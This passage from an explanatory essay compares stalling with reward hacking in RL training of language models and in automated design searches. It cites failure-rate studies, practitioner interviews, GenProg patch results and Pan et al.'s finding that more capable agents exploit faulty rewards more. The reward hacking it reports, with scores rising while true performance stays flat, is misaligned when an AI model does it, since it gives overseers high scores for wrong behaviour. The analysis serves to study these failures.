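| Llama-3.2-3B | 56.9% | 40.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 29.8% | 10.3% |
| Qwen3-4B | 21.8% | 1.3% |

The Llama model therefore learned nothing directly from about 6,000 of its problems. The run was still a modest success, as the model's average score on six maths tests rose from 17.8% to 21.9%. So failures can be common when counted by problem even if no run fails as a whole.

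These percentages don't show how many problems were beyond the models. Training lasted 500 steps, with 128 problems per step and eight answers per problem, so each problem received about 34 attempts on average, or about 17 for Qwen3-4B, which wrote only four answers each time. A problem with a steady 2% success rate has a 50% chance of going unsolved in 34 attempts. When Liao and colleagues added hints to problems where every answer had failed, the percentages fell to 30.0%, 8.2% and 1.0%.

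The choice of problems probably lowered the failure rates. Liao and colleagues started with 94,000 problems and removed about 30,000 whose reference solutions had failed an automatic check. They then drew the 15,000 from the remaining problems with fairly short reference solutions. Both steps probably removed some of the hardest problems.

In *VeriGate*, Agrawal, Liu and Huang (2026) measured the share of problems on which the model earned no reward, before training and again after one pass through the data.

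| Model | Problems | Before | After one pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | MATH | 45.6% | 39.9% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | DAPO-MATH | 82.9% | 78.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | MATH | 41.7% | 39.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | DAPO-MATH | 79.2% | 77.5% |

Qwen2.5-7B appears in both tables, and the share of problems it leaves unsolved at the end ranges from 10.3% to 77.5%. Part of the difference comes from counting over a whole run in one study and at a single point in the other. The choice of problems also matters, since the share nearly doubles between MATH and DAPO-MATH with the same model and counting method.

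### What practitioners report

Interviews can cover commercial work that never appears in a paper. For a January 2026 Epoch AI article, Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people at AI developers and at start-ups that build training tasks for language models. The interviewees consistently named resistance to reward hacking as the most important quality of a training task.

Reward hacking isn't necessarily more common than stalling, because developers can screen out tasks that would stall. Several interviewees wanted the model to succeed at least 2–3% of the time before training, or at least once in 64 or 128 attempts. A developer can measure the success rate by running the model and counting successes, but detecting reward hacking also requires checking whether those successes are genuine, which one founder said takes "many many iterations".

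Developers also have a financial reason to screen out unsolvable tasks. A task typically costs between $200 and $2,000 to build, and Barber and Denain cite an estimate that training uses about $2,400 of computation per task. An unsolvable task can therefore waste more money in training than it cost to build. Some developers may still keep a few tasks with a 0% success rate, because the model may learn to solve them after practising on others. But a task that no model solves could be impossible, so one founder wanted a person to solve such tasks first without seeing the answer.

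The interviewees ranked their concerns but gave no failure rates. In Booth and colleagues' study, 53% of experts wrote faulty reward functions for one very small task. That figure is a share of designers, and it doesn't count failed searches. An agent trained with a faulty reward function can still be acceptable if it never finds the policy that exploits the fault.

Google Cloud's *Reward hacking prevention*, a guide for AlphaEvolve users, treats convergence on the wrong solution as something to plan for. If the objective is a weighted sum of three scores, the search may raise the score that is easiest to improve and ignore the other two. The guide recommends lowering that score's weight and says finding suitable weights may take two or three trial runs. A project that follows this advice could have several failed runs and still produce a good design.

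### Both failures in the same sample

The results of GenProg, the program that repairs software bugs, allow a rare direct comparison. If we combine its developers' results with the later check of its patches, the 105 bugs divide as follows:

| Result | Bugs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| No patch that passed the tests | 50 | 48% |
| Accepted patch, but not a correct one | 53 | 50% |
| Correct patch | 2 | 2% |

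GenProg failed to find a patch about as often as it produced an incorrect one. Someone who trusted the tests would have put the failure rate at 48% instead of 98%. The balance between the two kinds of failure depends on how strict the tests were. Better tests would have rejected many of the 53 incorrect patches, and GenProg might then have found no patch for those bugs.

In Wang and colleagues' study of reward functions written by a language model, by contrast, rewards that an agent could collect repeatedly were a more common fault than rewards too weak to have any effect. This may be because the model added intermediate rewards, which an agent can earn without finishing the task, to tasks that originally rewarded only success.

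### Whether stronger searches turn stalls into reward hacking

Lehman and colleagues observe that a loophole is often easier for evolution to find than the intended solution. If so, a search that would have stalled could, with more computation, converge on a wrong design instead. Suppose a search draws designs at random and stops at the first one with a perfect score. One design in 10,000 exploits a loophole, and one in a million does the job properly.

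| Evaluations | Stalls | Converges wrongly | Succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 90.4% | 9.5% | 0.1% |
| 10,000 | 36.4% | 63.0% | 0.6% |
| 100,000 | 0.004% | 99.0% | 1.0% |
| 100,000, with the loophole closed | 90.5% | 0% | 9.5% |

With the loophole open, wrong convergence is 100 times as likely as success, however large the budget is. A small budget hides the fault because most runs end before they find the loophole. Closing the loophole makes success more likely but turns most of the wrong convergences back into stalls. The ratio of stalls to wrong convergences can therefore change during a project even if the designer does everything right.

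In an early experiment, more capable learners exploited faulty rewards more. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, trained agents in four environments and varied the size of their networks, the precision of their actions and the noise in their observations. More capable agents typically earned more of the reward they trained on but did worse by the designers' true measure, so the less capable agents hadn't simply failed to learn. In some cases, behaviour changed abruptly above a certain level of capability, and the true reward fell sharply. Pan and colleagues chose rewards that they knew were faulty, so the results don't show how often stronger searches are given faulty rewards in practice.

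When the check is reasonably sound, a more capable model can solve problems on which a weaker one stalls. In Liao and colleagues' study, the weakest model never produced a correct answer to 40.2% of the problems, compared with 1.3% for the strongest. The strongest model's average score on separate tests also rose during training, from 65.8% to 68.7%, which would be unlikely if it had only learned to exploit flaws in the check. The models also differed in their earlier training, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of capability.

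Changing the objective can produce reward hacking even when the search stays the same. Agrawal, Liu and Huang used a second model to score each step of the reasoning, to guide training on problems where every answer failed. When they combined these step scores into a single reward and trained on it directly, the scores rose but the share of correct answers stayed flat. The step scores were also less reliable on harder sets of problems, where partial credit is most needed. To fix this, they used the step scores only when every answer to a problem had failed, and compared steps with each other instead of rewarding a high total.

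Barber and Denain report that reward hacking by language models was less common in early 2026 than a year before, though developers still considered it a top concern. This is evidence against the claim that reward hacking must increase with capability, although the article gives no measurements. A random search finds loopholes in proportion to how common they are, whereas developers may be able to train a language model to avoid them.

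### Whether a badly specified system will just not work

On one view, a system with a badly written goal will usually do nothing useful, and therefore little harm. *Superintelligence 12*, a discussion post about a chapter of Nick Bostrom's book on advanced AI, suggests looking at the level at which the mistake occurs to tell whether a poorly designed system will fail in this way or competently do the wrong thing. If a driver types the wrong address into a satnav, it gives good directions to the wrong place, but if the satnav is wired incorrectly, it probably won't work at all.

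In an automated search, a fault in the encoding or the mutation code resembles the bad wiring, and an objective whose best-scoring design is wrong resembles the wrong address. Objectives without guidance fit the comparison less neatly, because the mistake is in how someone specified the goal, but the result is still a system that makes no progress. An all-or-nothing objective, for example, is like a satnav that has the right address but shows only whether the car has arrived.

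Several of the counts above support the reassuring view. Almost every run on valsartan_smarts failed completely, and GenProg found no acceptable patch for nearly half of its bugs. One researcher told Barber and Denain that there were many "useless bad environments" for training language models because people build faulty copies of websites. Exploiting a loophole also takes some competence. According to the post's summary of Bostrom's argument, the catastrophes he describes require a system that its designers have already made extremely capable.

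The main objection is that when a system stalls, designers revise the objective, change the search or add computation until the scores improve, and some of those changes may make the system converge on the wrong design. Designers are also unlikely to put a stalled system into use, whereas one that has converged on the wrong design can have excellent scores.

Suppose that out of 100 projects, 60 stall, ten converge on the wrong behavior and 30 succeed. Of the 70 failures, 86% are systems that don't work. But if the designers release every system with a good score, they release 40, and ten of those, or 25%, do the wrong thing. If inspection catches half of the ten before release, the share of released systems that do the wrong thing falls to five in 35, or 14%.
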